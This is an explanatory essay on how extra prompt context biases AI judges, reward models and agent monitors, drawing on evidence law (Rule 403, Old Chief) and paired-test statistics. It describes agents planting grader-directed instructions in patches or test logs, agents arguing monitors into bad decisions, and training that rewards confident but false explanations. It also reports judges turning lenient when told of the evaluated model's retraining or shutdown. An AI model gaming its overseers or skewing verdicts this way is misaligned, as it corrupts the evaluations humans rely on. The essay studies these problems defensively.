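# Shielding AI Judges and Overseers from Prejudicial Context: Lessons from Evidence Law

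## AI judges, the information that reaches them, and the comparison with a trial

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write more text and code than people can check, and other language models do much of the checking. These models grade answers, produce the scores used to train newer models, and monitor AI agents, which are models that act on a computer through tools such as a command line. Their verdicts should depend on the work under review, but they can also be affected by other text in the prompt, which is everything a model receives before it answers. That text might include an earlier grade for the same work or a reviewer's passing remark. Courts have long faced the same problem with juries. A court can withhold information from jurors, tell them to disregard it, or control when they hear it, and each remedy has a counterpart in software.

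### Judges, reward models and monitors

An overseer is a model that evaluates another model's work. The most common kind is the AI judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe its usual input as the user's request and the answer, sometimes with a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a reference answer. A judge that checks a summary against its source also receives the source. Standard templates have no field for the rest of the system, such as the policy the judged model had to follow.

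AI judges return short outputs. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that returned a score from 0 to 5, a yes or no on acceptance, a rationale and any warning flags. A score of 4 or more counted as a pass. Other judges read two answers and name the better one. Some judges also have tools. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that receive an agent's whole trajectory, the record of every step it took, and can then run code, query the database or open the files to check whether the work succeeded. Developers use AI judges to rank models on benchmarks, to filter content, and to decide whether a draft goes back for another round of revision.

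A reward model is a model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, write it as a function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. The older, discriminative design computes the number directly. Developers train it on pairs in which response $y_a$ was the preferred one and $y_b$ the other, and minimise

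$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. A generative reward model instead writes out its comparison in words, much as an AI judge does. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's account of one of its training runs, describes a model of this type. It reads the conversation so far, the latest request and two candidate responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then gives both a helpfulness score and ranks them.

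Training uses these scores to adjust the model that wrote the responses. Under GRPO, a common algorithm, that model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and response $i$ receives the weight $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. A positive weight makes similar responses more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. A remark that raises every score in the group by the same amount therefore cancels out, but one that raises only one response's score, such as that response's praise of itself, does not, and training will reinforce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also points out that the raw score expresses a learned preference, which need not be a calibrated probability that the answer is correct.

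The same model often serves as both reward model and judge. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplied the rewards during training and then judged the results on all four benchmarks. If a feature of its prompt biases such a model, the bias can distort the training and also keep the evaluation from detecting the distortion.

A monitor watches an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, for misconduct or error. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers behaviour ranging from plain mistakes to unauthorised actions and strategies. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is about to run, and allows or blocks each command. It first makes a quick yes-or-no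 judgement, then reviews only the flagged commands more slowly, with written reasoning.

This monitor replaces a person who would otherwise click "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In a controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor caught it 89% of the time. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans starting August 14, 2026. OpenAI monitors its internal agents in layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that the system covered tens of millions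 of coding trajectories in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts.

### How extra information gets into the prompt

Software assembles most of these prompts from a template and fills the slots with whatever the pipeline has stored, so prejudicial details can get in without anyone intending harm. For example, a system that sends a weak draft back for revision and then grades the new version has the attempt number and the last score in its records, and its developers might naturally include both in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a block of just two lines to their prompts, "Attempt: k (This is a revision)" and "Prior score: a", where k and a stand for numbers. An earlier verdict can also arrive as a label from a previous stage of the pipeline or from the judge's own previous round.

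Notes from a first screening reach the judge the same way. Brown and colleagues mention a human reviewer's comment, a triage label from a cheaper model, and a rubric worded as if a particular failure were expected. In one of their cases, an agent had moved a database of 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the run when its prompt included a single sentence saying that an expert had found the work incomplete.

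Author names reach AI judges because logs record them. The names affect language models' judgments, as they do people's. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% when the attribution changed.

The transcript also contains the agent's own account of its work, including explanations of its plan and reports of success. Anthropic removes these messages before its monitor reads the transcript, so that the agent can't argue the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a command. By contrast, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning.

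Finally, a developer who writes instructions for a judge may well explain what the grades are for, since such background often helps models with other tasks. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence of this kind to an otherwise fixed prompt. It told the judge either that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient, even when told about the release, which called for more care.

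### A case file

In an invented example that combines these routes, an AI judge must decide whether a code patch, a small set of changes to a program, fixes a bug in an online shop. The judge's prompt contains seven items.

| Item | Content | Why it is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The task | Customers who press "Pay" twice get two charges; stop this | It sets the question |
| 2. The patch | Fourteen changed lines that reject a second request with the same order number | It is the work under judgment |
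| 3. The test log | All 36 existing tests pass, and so does a new one that the agent wrote | It records how the program behaved |
| 4. The agent's explanation | "The root cause is fixed and the change is fully tested" | The transcript includes it |
| 5. An earlier judge's score | 2 out of 5, from a cheaper AI judge | The pipeline stores every score |
| 6. The author | The name of the model that wrote the patch | The log records it by default |
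| 7. The consequence | A low score will lead to retraining of that model | A developer explained the purpose of the grades |

The patch is the item to be judged. The other six entries are context, meaning everything else an overseer receives. Suppose the patch works. The test log supports that conclusion but does not settle it, because the agent wrote the only test relevant to the bug, and that test may not reproduce two quick presses of the button. A judge therefore has something useful to add even where tests exist. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a related case for coding agents in training, and supplements test results with a generative reward model that applies a rubric.

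### The parts of a trial

In common-law trials, such as those in England and the United States, the fact-finder decides what happened. In the cases that evidence law mainly addresses, the fact-finder is usually a jury, though in many trials a judge sits alone and decides the facts. Evidence is the testimony, documents and objects that the parties offer to prove or disprove a fact. A jury may consider a piece of evidence only if it is admissible, meaning that the rules allow its use. When one side objects, the trial judge rules on the point, often with the jury out of the room. The judge therefore acts as a gatekeeper who decides what the jury will see.

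Despite its name, an AI judge does the work of the jury. The trial judge's counterpart is the engineer who designs the prompt, or the program that fills it in, and in the case file neither has ruled on whether any item should be included. Items 5 and 6 are there because the data existed and the template had room. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate groups of agents, recommends that evaluators treat what the judge sees as part of the evaluation protocol and report it. That would at least make the choice of information a deliberate one that others could question. A court is also protected by an opposing party with every reason to object, but no one in the case file has that role.

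A trial judge who sits without a jury decides both which evidence is admissible and what the facts are, and so has to hear a disputed confession before excluding it. An AI judge whose prompt contains item 5 and an instruction to ignore it is in much the same position.

### Three kinds of unwanted context

Context is prejudicial when it moves a verdict more than its relevance to the question justifies, or in a way it should not. Item 7 is a clear example of irrelevant context. Whether a model faces retraining has no bearing on whether customers pay twice, so the judge should give it no weight and loses nothing useful if the line is removed.

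Item 5 is harder because an earlier score may be relevant and still get too much weight. Suppose the cheaper judge gives low scores to 60% of faulty patches and 30% of sound ones. A low score is then twice as likely for a faulty patch, so someone who began at even odds should move to two to one, or about a 67% chance that the patch is faulty. An AI judge that behaves as though the chance were 90% has given the score too much weight. If the AI judge has already read the test log that the cheaper judge relied on, even 67% is too high, because the log would count twice. In evidence law, the probative value of a piece of information is how much it should change belief about the fact in question. Item 5 is difficult largely because nobody has measured its probative value.

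The author's name (item 6) doesn't fit neatly under either description. Stronger models write working patches more often, so the name is some evidence of whether the patch works. But if the evaluation is meant to find out which model is stronger, a judge that relies on the name lets the model's existing reputation influence the result.

People plant context to change the verdict. A comment inside the patch might state that a senior engineer has approved it, or the program might print an instruction to the grader into the test log. Anthropic lists instructions hidden in files, web pages and tool outputs as one of four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Intent can be hard to identify. Item 4 could be an honest summary, or it could result from training against a judge that gave higher scores to confident explanations. In the second case nobody planted anything, but the effect is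 similar. Planted text also tends to sit inside items 2 and 3, which the judge needs. Unlike a leftover score in a metadata field, it has an author who can adapt it to the defences in place.

### Where the comparison is weak

An AI judge can start again from a fresh prompt that omits the earlier score, and no trace of the score remains unless the surrounding software has stored something. The same model can therefore judge the same patch with and without item 5, which makes a paired test possible. Brown and colleagues used this method, with three runs in each condition and a majority vote. A court cannot run such a test because jurors cannot unhear a remark or try the same case again without knowledge of the first trial.

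The repeats are necessary because results can change between identical runs, so comparing one run with the score to one run without it would reveal little about the score's effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an identical set-up and found that 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. The figure may be lower elsewhere, because the study chose two models that were nearly tied.

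The other major difference is that a defendant has rights. A court may exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it through an illegal search, even if that makes the verdict less accurate. The model that wrote the patch has no comparable rights. Hiding item 5 or item 7 is therefore justified only if it improves the judge's verdicts, and engineers have no reason to copy a rule of evidence that exists for another purpose.

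AI judging also differs from a trial in scale. A jury decides one case, whereas a single prompt template may produce thousands of verdicts with the same flaw. If those verdicts are used as rewards in training, the model being judged will learn to give the kind of explanation that scored well.

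## How evidence law decides what a fact-finder may hear

Trials in United States federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the current text of the rules discussed below. A later U.S. Supreme Court order, effective December 1, 2026, amends only Rule 801, on hearsay (roughly, statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert). To rule on a disputed piece of evidence, a trial judge works through a short series of questions that can also be asked about the case file of the double-charging patch.

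### Relevance

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome. This standard is very easy to meet. If a witness saw a red car near the bank on the day of a robbery and the defendant owns a red car, the testimony is relevant, even though thousands of other people own one. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise, and it excludes irrelevant evidence without any weighing.

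Of the seven items in the case file, only the warning about retraining clearly fails the relevance test. The earlier score and the author's name both pass because each shifts the odds a little. When an item is relevant only if some other fact is true, Rule 104(b) also requires enough proof of that fact. The test log is one such item, since it is relevant only if it came from this version of the patch.

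### Weighing value against danger

Under Rule 403, a trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if its probative value is "substantially outweighed" by the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing or misleading the jury, or of delay, wasted time and needless repetition. Summaries of the rule often omit "substantially". *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005), for example, describes it as excluding evidence whose value is simply outweighed. That version would let a judge exclude evidence that did slightly more harm than good. The actual wording does not, so the rule favours admission. Rule 412, by contrast, favours exclusion in civil cases about sexual misconduct, where evidence of the alleged victim's sexual history is admitted only if its value substantially outweighs the harm.

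The word "may" also matters because it leaves the decision largely to the trial judge. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count showing that appeals courts reversed only thirty verdicts for errors about evidence in 1990, when federal district courts were holding about 20,000 trials a year. In sixteen of those cases the trial judge had wrongly admitted evidence, and in fourteen the judge had wrongly excluded it. In practice, what a jury hears depends mostly on the trial judge's estimate of the evidence's value and danger.

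The committee that drafted Rule 403 defined unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. Fingerprints on the gun do great damage to the defence, but they are not unfairly prejudicial. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a leading case on the rule, describes two ways an old conviction can be. Jurors may take it as stronger proof of the new crime than it is, or they may remain unsure of guilt and convict anyway because they think a bad person deserves punishment.

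Prejudicial evidence can distort what jurors believe or lower the amount of proof they demand. The same distinction applies to AI judges. An earlier score of 2 out of 5 may lead an AI judge to overestimate the chance of a defect. A warning that low scores lead to retraining contains no information about the defect, but it can make one kind of mistake seem worse than the other. The leniency that Gupta and colleagues observed is consistent with this second effect, though a changed verdict alone isn't enough to tell which effect occurred.

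Trial judges also have alternatives to exclusion. In the official note to *Rule 403*, the drafting committee asked them to consider whether a limiting instruction would be effective and whether the party had other means of proving the point. The Supreme Court decided *Old Chief* on the second consideration.

### Character and settlement offers

For some kinds of evidence, the rule-makers did the weighing in advance. Rule 404 bars a party from using a person's character, or their other crimes, wrongs or acts, to prove that the person acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor can't argue that a man probably committed a burglary because he has two earlier burglary convictions. Justice Robert Jackson gave the reason in a 1948 case that *Old Chief* quotes at length. Courts consider character relevant, but they fear that a jury will give it too much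 weight and prejudge a person with a bad record.

The ban covers a line of reasoning, so the same fact may be admissible for another purpose. If the earlier burglaries involved an unusual home-made tool and the police found the same tool at the new scene, the old crimes may help to show who committed the new one. Rule 404(b) lists motive, intent, knowledge and identity among the permitted purposes. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must normally state the purpose and the reasoning behind it in a written notice before trial.

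Prompt designers could borrow that requirement. Someone who wants to keep the author's name in the case file would have to give a reason other than "this model usually writes bad patches". For example, the AI judge might be able to tell from the name which coding conventions the author had been instructed to follow. Often, though, there would be no such reason.

Lawyers disagree about how far the character rule should reach. Congress's exceptions for sexual assault and child molestation cases took effect in 1995, after the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy body, had recommended something different. Goode (2024) argues for abolishing the rule in civil cases because it too often keeps out evidence that jurors should be allowed to consider. A categorical rule removes the need to judge each piece of evidence separately, but it will be wrong in some cases.

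Rule 408 covers settlement negotiations. Suppose a company facing a claim for $200,000 offers $20,000 to end the dispute. The claimant may not use the offer to prove that the company was at fault or how much it owes. A court may admit the offer for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

### A less inflammatory substitute

Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight in which someone fired at least one shot. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, with using a firearm in a violent crime, and with breaking a law that bars most people with a felony conviction from having a gun. To prove the last charge, they had to show that he had such a conviction. His was for an assault that caused serious injury, a crime uncomfortably similar to the new charges.

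Old Chief offered to admit that he had a qualifying conviction if the jury was not told what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge allowed the refusal. The jurors therefore learned of the assault and the five-year sentence, and they convicted him on every count.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, first rejected Old Chief's argument that the name of the crime was irrelevant. The name helped to show that he was among the people barred from having guns, and evidence can be relevant under Rule 401 even when other proof is available. The trial judge considers that other proof at the next step, when assessing probative value under Rule 403.

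Souter considered two ways for a trial judge to weigh an item of evidence. The first was to treat each item as "an island", with its own value and its own danger. But then a party could always choose the most inflammatory way of proving a point, knowing that if the judge excluded it, the milder version would still be available. The Court therefore preferred to compare the item with its available substitutes. If a substitute proves the point as well and carries less danger, the judge discounts the value of the original before weighing it against the danger. Old Chief's admission established everything the gun law required, and the official record added only the name of the crime, which was the dangerous part.

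Defendants still cannot always keep out evidence they dislike by admitting what it would prove. Souter wrote that "a syllogism is not a story", and that prosecutors may generally prove their case with evidence of their own choosing. Testimony about a shooting can show motive and intent as well as the act, and jurors who notice something missing may wonder what someone is hiding. The earlier conviction, by contrast, was a legal status from before the events on trial, so replacing the record with an admission left no gap in the story. The Court limited its holding to proof of that status.

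Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in dissent, doubted that the gap was so harmless, because a jury told of an unnamed felony might be just as puzzled. She argued that a limiting instruction could deal with any remaining harm. Old Chief's own trial casts doubt on that solution. The trial judge told jurors to consider the conviction only in assessing Old Chief's credibility as a witness, although he had not testified. If they had followed that instruction literally, they would have had to acquit him on the gun-possession charge, which required proof of the conviction.

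Looking for a substitute is useful in prompt design too. If the AI judge needs to know that the patch is a revision, the prompt can include that fact without the earlier score. The agent's claim that the change is "fully tested" adds little when the test log is in the same prompt. Reliably removing such details is a separate engineering problem.

### Accuracy and other aims

Most of the exclusions discussed so far are meant to help the fact-finder decide more accurately. Wistrich and colleagues, following the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, call rules with this aim intrinsic. Extrinsic rules serve some other policy, and courts accept that they may make verdicts less accurate. Under the attorney–client privilege, for example, courts exclude a client's confession to a lawyer, even though it could be excellent evidence, so that people can speak freely to their lawyers.

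Rule 408 has both aims. An offer to settle is weak evidence of fault, because the company may simply want to end the dispute. The drafting committee put more weight on encouraging settlement, since few people would make an offer if their opponents could show it to the jury.

That second reason concerns behaviour long before any trial. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico applied similar thinking to character evidence. On this view, a main purpose of trials is to give people a reason to behave well, and evidence serves that purpose only to the extent that it depends on what they do. Suppose a man with a criminal record faces a $10,000 fine for a certain act. If the court hears about his record, it will fine him 70% of the time if he did it and 50% of the time if he didn't, so committing the act adds $2,000 to his expected fine. If the court doesn't hear about the record, the figures are 60%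 and 20%, and the act adds $4,000. The record makes a fine more likely whatever he does, so it weakens his reason to obey the law. This argument works even if jurors give character the weight it deserves.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2010) argue in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior* that people often choose a worse course of action because it will look better as evidence in court. A doctor, for instance, might order an unnecessary scan to have it on record. This behaviour also gives courts more evidence, which makes their decisions cheaper and more accurate. Parchomovsky and Stein conclude that this benefit sometimes exceeds the social cost and sometimes falls far short of it.

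Most extrinsic rules have no counterpart in automated oversight, but the incentive argument applies whenever verdicts serve as rewards in training. In Sanchirico's account, useful evidence is easier to produce for someone who behaved well. A passing test log roughly meets this condition if the agent can't tamper with the tests, because the surest way to get one is to write a working patch. A confident explanation is just as easy to produce when the patch doesn't work. A reward model that gives credit for confident explanations will encourage them, so hiding them may be justified even if seeing them would make current verdicts slightly more accurate.

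### When exclusion brings a belief closer to the truth

Basic probability theory shows when exclusion meant to improve accuracy does so. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, Posner (1999) applied Bayes' theorem to the American rules and judged them fairly efficient. The calculation below uses the theorem on an invented case.

Let $O$ be the odds that the patch is defective before the AI judge sees some piece of evidence $E$. Odds are the probability of a defect divided by the probability of no defect, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio,

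$$L=\frac{P(E\mid \text{defective})}{P(E\mid \text{sound})}.$$

The correct new odds are $O\times L$. Evidence with $L=1$ changes nothing and is irrelevant in the sense of Rule 401. Suppose that $L$ is above 1, so that the evidence points towards a defect, and that the AI judge responds as if the ratio were some other number $M$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{correct: } \ln O+\ln L \qquad \text{admitted: } \ln O+\ln M \qquad \text{excluded: } \ln O$$

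Exclusion misses the correct value by $\ln L$, and admission misses it by $|\ln M-\ln L|$. Exclusion is therefore closer to the truth in two situations:

$$M>L^2 \quad\text{or}\quad M<1.$$

In the first case, the AI judge gives the evidence too much weight. In the second, it mistakes a sign of a defect for a sign of soundness.

Suppose the evidence is a reviewer's passing remark that the patch "looks rushed", and reviewers say this about 30% of defective patches and 20% of sound ones, so $L=1.5$. If the AI judge reacts as though $M=6$, the results are as follows.

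| | Odds of a defect | Probability of a defect | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark given its proper weight | 0.375 | 27% | 0 |
| Remark admitted and exaggerated | 1.5 | 60% | 1.39 |
| Remark excluded | 0.25 | 20% | 0.41 |

The AI judge ends up closer to the correct 27% if it never sees the remark. Here $L^2$ is 2.25, and $M$ is well above it.

This condition is equivalent to $M/L>L$, so the factor of exaggeration must exceed the true strength of the evidence. Weak evidence is therefore the best candidate for exclusion. A fact-finder can exaggerate strong evidence quite badly and still do better with it than without it. If the remark had a true ratio of 3 and the AI judge still treated it as 6, the correct belief would be 43%. Admitting the remark would lead to a belief of 60%, which is closer to correct than the 20% that would result from excluding it.

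The word "substantially" in Rule 403 would make the test for exclusion stricter. Suppose a gatekeeper excludes evidence only when the error from admitting it is more than $k$ times the error from excluding it. The condition for exaggerated evidence becomes $M>L^{1+k}$. With $k=2$, the threshold in the example rises from 2.25 to about 3.4, and the gatekeeper still excludes the remark. A court has reasons to set $k$ above 1, including the parties' interest in presenting their own case. That interest doesn't apply to a field in a prompt template, so $k=1$ seems a sensible starting point for an AI judge.

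The calculation can mislead when the AI judge's belief has to be turned into a verdict. If the pipeline rejects any patch with more than a 50% chance of a defect, a judge that exaggerates the remark's weight wrongly rejects the patch, and excluding the remark prevents that mistake. But if the pipeline rejects at 25%, the correct belief of 27% calls for rejection. The judge that exaggerates the remark's weight then reaches the right verdict by luck, while the judge that never saw the remark wrongly accepts the patch. The formula also doesn't cover context that changes how much proof the AI judge demands without changing its belief.

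A trial judge can only guess at $L$ and $M$, but an engineer can estimate both. The engineer can estimate $L$ from past patches of known quality by comparing how often the remark accompanied good and bad ones. A paired test gives $M$ if the AI judge reports a probability. If adding the remark moves that probability from 20% to 60%, then $M=6$. Both estimates are averages, and the same words may mean more in one case than in another.

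### An earlier verdict on the same evidence

The earlier judge's score needs more care, because the AI judge has already read the material behind it. What counts is how much the score $V$ adds to that material $E$:

$$L_{V\mid E}=\frac{P(V\mid \text{defective},E)}{P(V\mid \text{sound},E)}.$$

This ratio can be far smaller than the ratio for the score alone. The cheaper judge in the case file gave low scores to 60% of faulty patches and 30% of sound ones, a ratio of 2. Suppose the only evidence it used was a gap in the test log, which appears for 75% of faulty patches and 25% of sound ones. Suppose it gives a low score to 75% of patches with the gap and 15% of patches without it, whether or not the patch is faulty. These figures produce the same 60% and 30%. But among patches with the gap, low scores are equally common for faulty and sound ones, so the ratio is 1 for an AI judge that has seen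 the gap.

An AI judge that starts at 20% and sees the gap should move to 43%. If it then counts the low score as fresh evidence with a ratio of 2, it reaches 60%. The error comes from counting the gap twice, and it can occur even if the score doesn't look misleading and the cheaper judge is quite good at judging. Since $L^2$ is also 1, any weight the AI judge gives to the score moves it away from the correct estimate.

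In *Old Chief*, Justice Souter cited a leading treatise's suggestion that "probative value" in Rule 403 means marginal probative value, or what an item adds to the other evidence. The rule's reference to needless repetition supports this reading. An earlier AI judge's score does add something if that judge ran the code, had access to other files, or noticed a problem that the present judge would miss, so it is worth checking for these before deleting the score field.

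### The case for hearing everything

All of this depends on $M$ differing from $L$. A fact-finder who gives every item its proper weight can't gain accuracy from exclusion, because for $L$ above 1, $M=L$ is never above $L^2$ or below 1. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made broadly this objection to exclusion in the early nineteenth century. He wanted courts to hear nearly everything, apart from material that was irrelevant or would cause more delay, expense and vexation than it was worth. If some kind of evidence tended to mislead, he wanted fact-finders to be advised on how to weigh it. Scholars call this approach free proof, and it resembles practice in many continental European courts, where professionals take part in deciding the facts.

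History seems to support the view that the rules excluding evidence exist because of juries. In an 1898 treatise, the American scholar James Bradley Thayer wrote that these rules grew out of the jury, and *Bifurcation and the Law of Evidence* accepts this as probably true. Park (1998) also discusses Thayer's explanation in *An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence*. If lay jurors are the reason for the rules, a judge trying a case without a jury should need few of them.

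Many American trial judges behave accordingly and apply the rules loosely when there is no jury. According to the reasoning Wistrich and colleagues set out, experience may help a trial judge see past the prejudicial side of evidence, and someone who understands why a privilege exists has more motivation to respect it. When they tested this, trial judges often struggled to ignore what they had heard. The evidence about jurors is more mixed. Sklansky argues in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* that instructions to jurors probably work, though imperfectly.

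Schauer (2006), in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, rejects the inference that because evidence rules originated with the jury, only the jury can justify them. His central question, as summarized in Trial Ad Notes' *Is evidence law just for juries* (2007), is why anyone should think trial judges less prone to errors of reasoning than other people. *Binding Hercules* (2023), a proposal about trials without juries, cites his discussion of research showing that professionals tend to overestimate their own abilities. A trial judge who sincerely promises to give a piece of evidence the weight it deserves may still give it too much.

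Schauer also argues that when a court refuses weak evidence, the parties have a reason to look for something better. This argument applies even if everyone reasons correctly. A lawyer who can't repeat what a bystander said may have to find the bystander, who can then answer questions. The weak evidence should then be compared with whatever replaces it, much as in *Old Chief*. Similarly, if developers in a pipeline could no longer rely on the agent's statement that its patch was fully tested, they would have more reason to write an independent test for two quick presses of the button.

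Schauer also connects evidence law with the law's general preference for rules. A speed limit applies even to drivers who could safely go faster, because lawmakers do not trust each driver to judge whether they are one of them. A rule against hearsay will likewise exclude some reliable statements, but it may still produce fewer mistakes than leaving the decision about each statement to the person it is about to influence. Defenders of free proof have a good answer to badly drawn rules, which is to repeal them, and Goode's criticism of the civil character rule takes this form. Their answer to the problem of self-assessment is weaker. A trial judge sitting alone must estimate how far an item would mislead them before deciding whether to hear it, and judges who overrate a kind of evidence will have difficulty noticing that they do.

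An AI judge has the same difficulty when asked whether an earlier score would influence it, but engineers don't need to rely on its answer because they can use a paired test to measure how much the verdict moves. They can therefore settle the disagreement between Bentham and Schauer for AI judges one item at a time, though the answer may change when a new model replaces the old one. If the new model gives a reviewer's remark roughly its proper weight, Bentham's advice applies and the remark should go back into the prompt.

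## How outside information changes an AI judge's verdict

### The paired test

In a paired test, the AI judge assesses the same items, such as 200 code patches, with and without a piece of context. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so a consistent difference between the two sets of verdicts must come from the added context.

Let $v_i=1$ if the AI judge rejects patch $i$ without the context and $v_i=0$ if it accepts the patch, and let $v_i^c$ be its verdict with the context. The verdict shift over $N$ patches, in percentage points, is

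$$\Delta V=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^c-v_i\right).$$

A positive shift means that the context made the judge stricter. The flip rate is the share of patches for which $v_i^c\neq v_i$, whichever way the verdict moved. Neither measure requires anyone to know which verdicts are correct. If engineers do know, they can also calculate

$$H=\frac{\text{verdicts correct without the context and wrong with it}}{\text{verdicts correct without the context}},$$

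$$G=\frac{\text{verdicts wrong without the context and correct with it}}{\text{verdicts wrong without the context}}.$$

$H$ is the harmful flip rate and $G$ is the helpful flip rate.

Suppose engineers test the effect of the author's name by attributing all 200 patches to a model with a poor reputation. Every verdict that changes goes from acceptance to rejection.

| | Patches | Rejected without the name | Rejected with the name |
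|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Sound | 100 | 20 | 32 |

Accuracy hardly moves, from 80% to 79%. Yet 22 verdicts have changed, and the verdict shift is 11 points towards rejection. Of the 160 verdicts that were correct without the name, 12 are now wrong, so $H$ is 7.5%. Of the 40 that were wrong, 10 are now correct, so $G$ is 25%. If $a$ is the accuracy without the context, accuracy changes by

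$$G(1-a)-Ha,$$

which here is $0.05-0.06=-0.01$. The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, but they affect different patches. The model whose name is on the patches now has 32 of its 100 sound patches rejected instead of 20, and if the verdicts serve as rewards, training will discourage some of its good work.

The verdict shift can hide changes in the same way. A name that made the judge stricter on 11 patches and more lenient on 11 others would produce a shift of zero and a flip rate of 11%.

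Ordinary variation between runs also produces flips. If an AI judge rejects a borderline patch 90% of the time, two identical runs will give different verdicts on it with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%. A flip rate therefore means little until engineers compare it with the rate between identical runs. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so a strong imbalance is better evidence of an effect. If 20 verdicts change and 15 of them become stricter, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, uses this reasoning.

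A careful experiment also includes a third version of the prompt, with neutral text of about the same length in place of the context. Otherwise the added length might explain the result.

### Harmless error

Appeal courts face a similar question in individual cases. When a trial judge wrongly lets the jury hear something, the verdict can still stand if the error was harmless. Under Rule 103(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can challenge a ruling only if the error affected a substantial right. For most errors, federal courts apply *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946) and ask whether the error substantially influenced the verdict. For constitutional errors, *Chapman v. California* (1967) requires the prosecution to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict.

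The judges on appeal must work out from the written record whether the jurors would still have convicted Old Chief on the other charges if they had not learned that his earlier conviction was for assault. To do this, the judges have to consider how strong the remaining evidence was and imagine how the jurors would have responded to it.

An engineer can test how a disputed line affects an AI judge by deleting the line and rerunning the prompt. Suppose the judge rejects a patch in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in 6 of 20 without it. The line has raised the estimated chance of rejection from 30% to 90%, and a court would be unlikely to call that harmless. The test doesn't show which verdict is correct, and it works only while the same model version is available.

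### A warning about consequences

Gupta and colleagues ran one of the larger paired tests, in which they told AI judges what would happen to the models under evaluation. They used 150 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 150 adversarial prompts from WildGuard, and 80 ordinary questions from MT-Bench. For each of these 380 prompts, they collected a good answer, a subtly harmful or flawed one, a refusal, and an openly harmful one. They fixed all 1,520 responses before any judging began.

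Three AI judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled every response safe or unsafe. Each judge did this under a neutral prompt and under each of the three messages described earlier, about retraining, shutdown and release to the public. Together, they made 18,240 judgments.

In the most prominent result, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the evaluated model's release to millions of users. The 9.8-point drop amounts to about 15 of the 150 responses. Gupta and colleagues had expected this message to make judges stricter and the threat of shutdown to make them most lenient, but the shutdown message lowered this judge's rate on these responses by only 2.3 points. They suggest that training models to please people may have taught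 them to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important, but they did not test this explanation.

More lenient verdicts are not always less accurate. When Qwen2.5-72B read the retraining message, it called 15 fewer of the 600 HarmBench responses unsafe. Four of those were good answers that it no longer wrongly flagged, and the other 11 were harmful responses that it now let through. The verdict shift was therefore −2.5 points, while accuracy fell by 7 in 600, or 1.2 points. The accuracy figure depends on treating every subtly harmful response as unsafe, although the researchers made those responses ambiguous on purpose.

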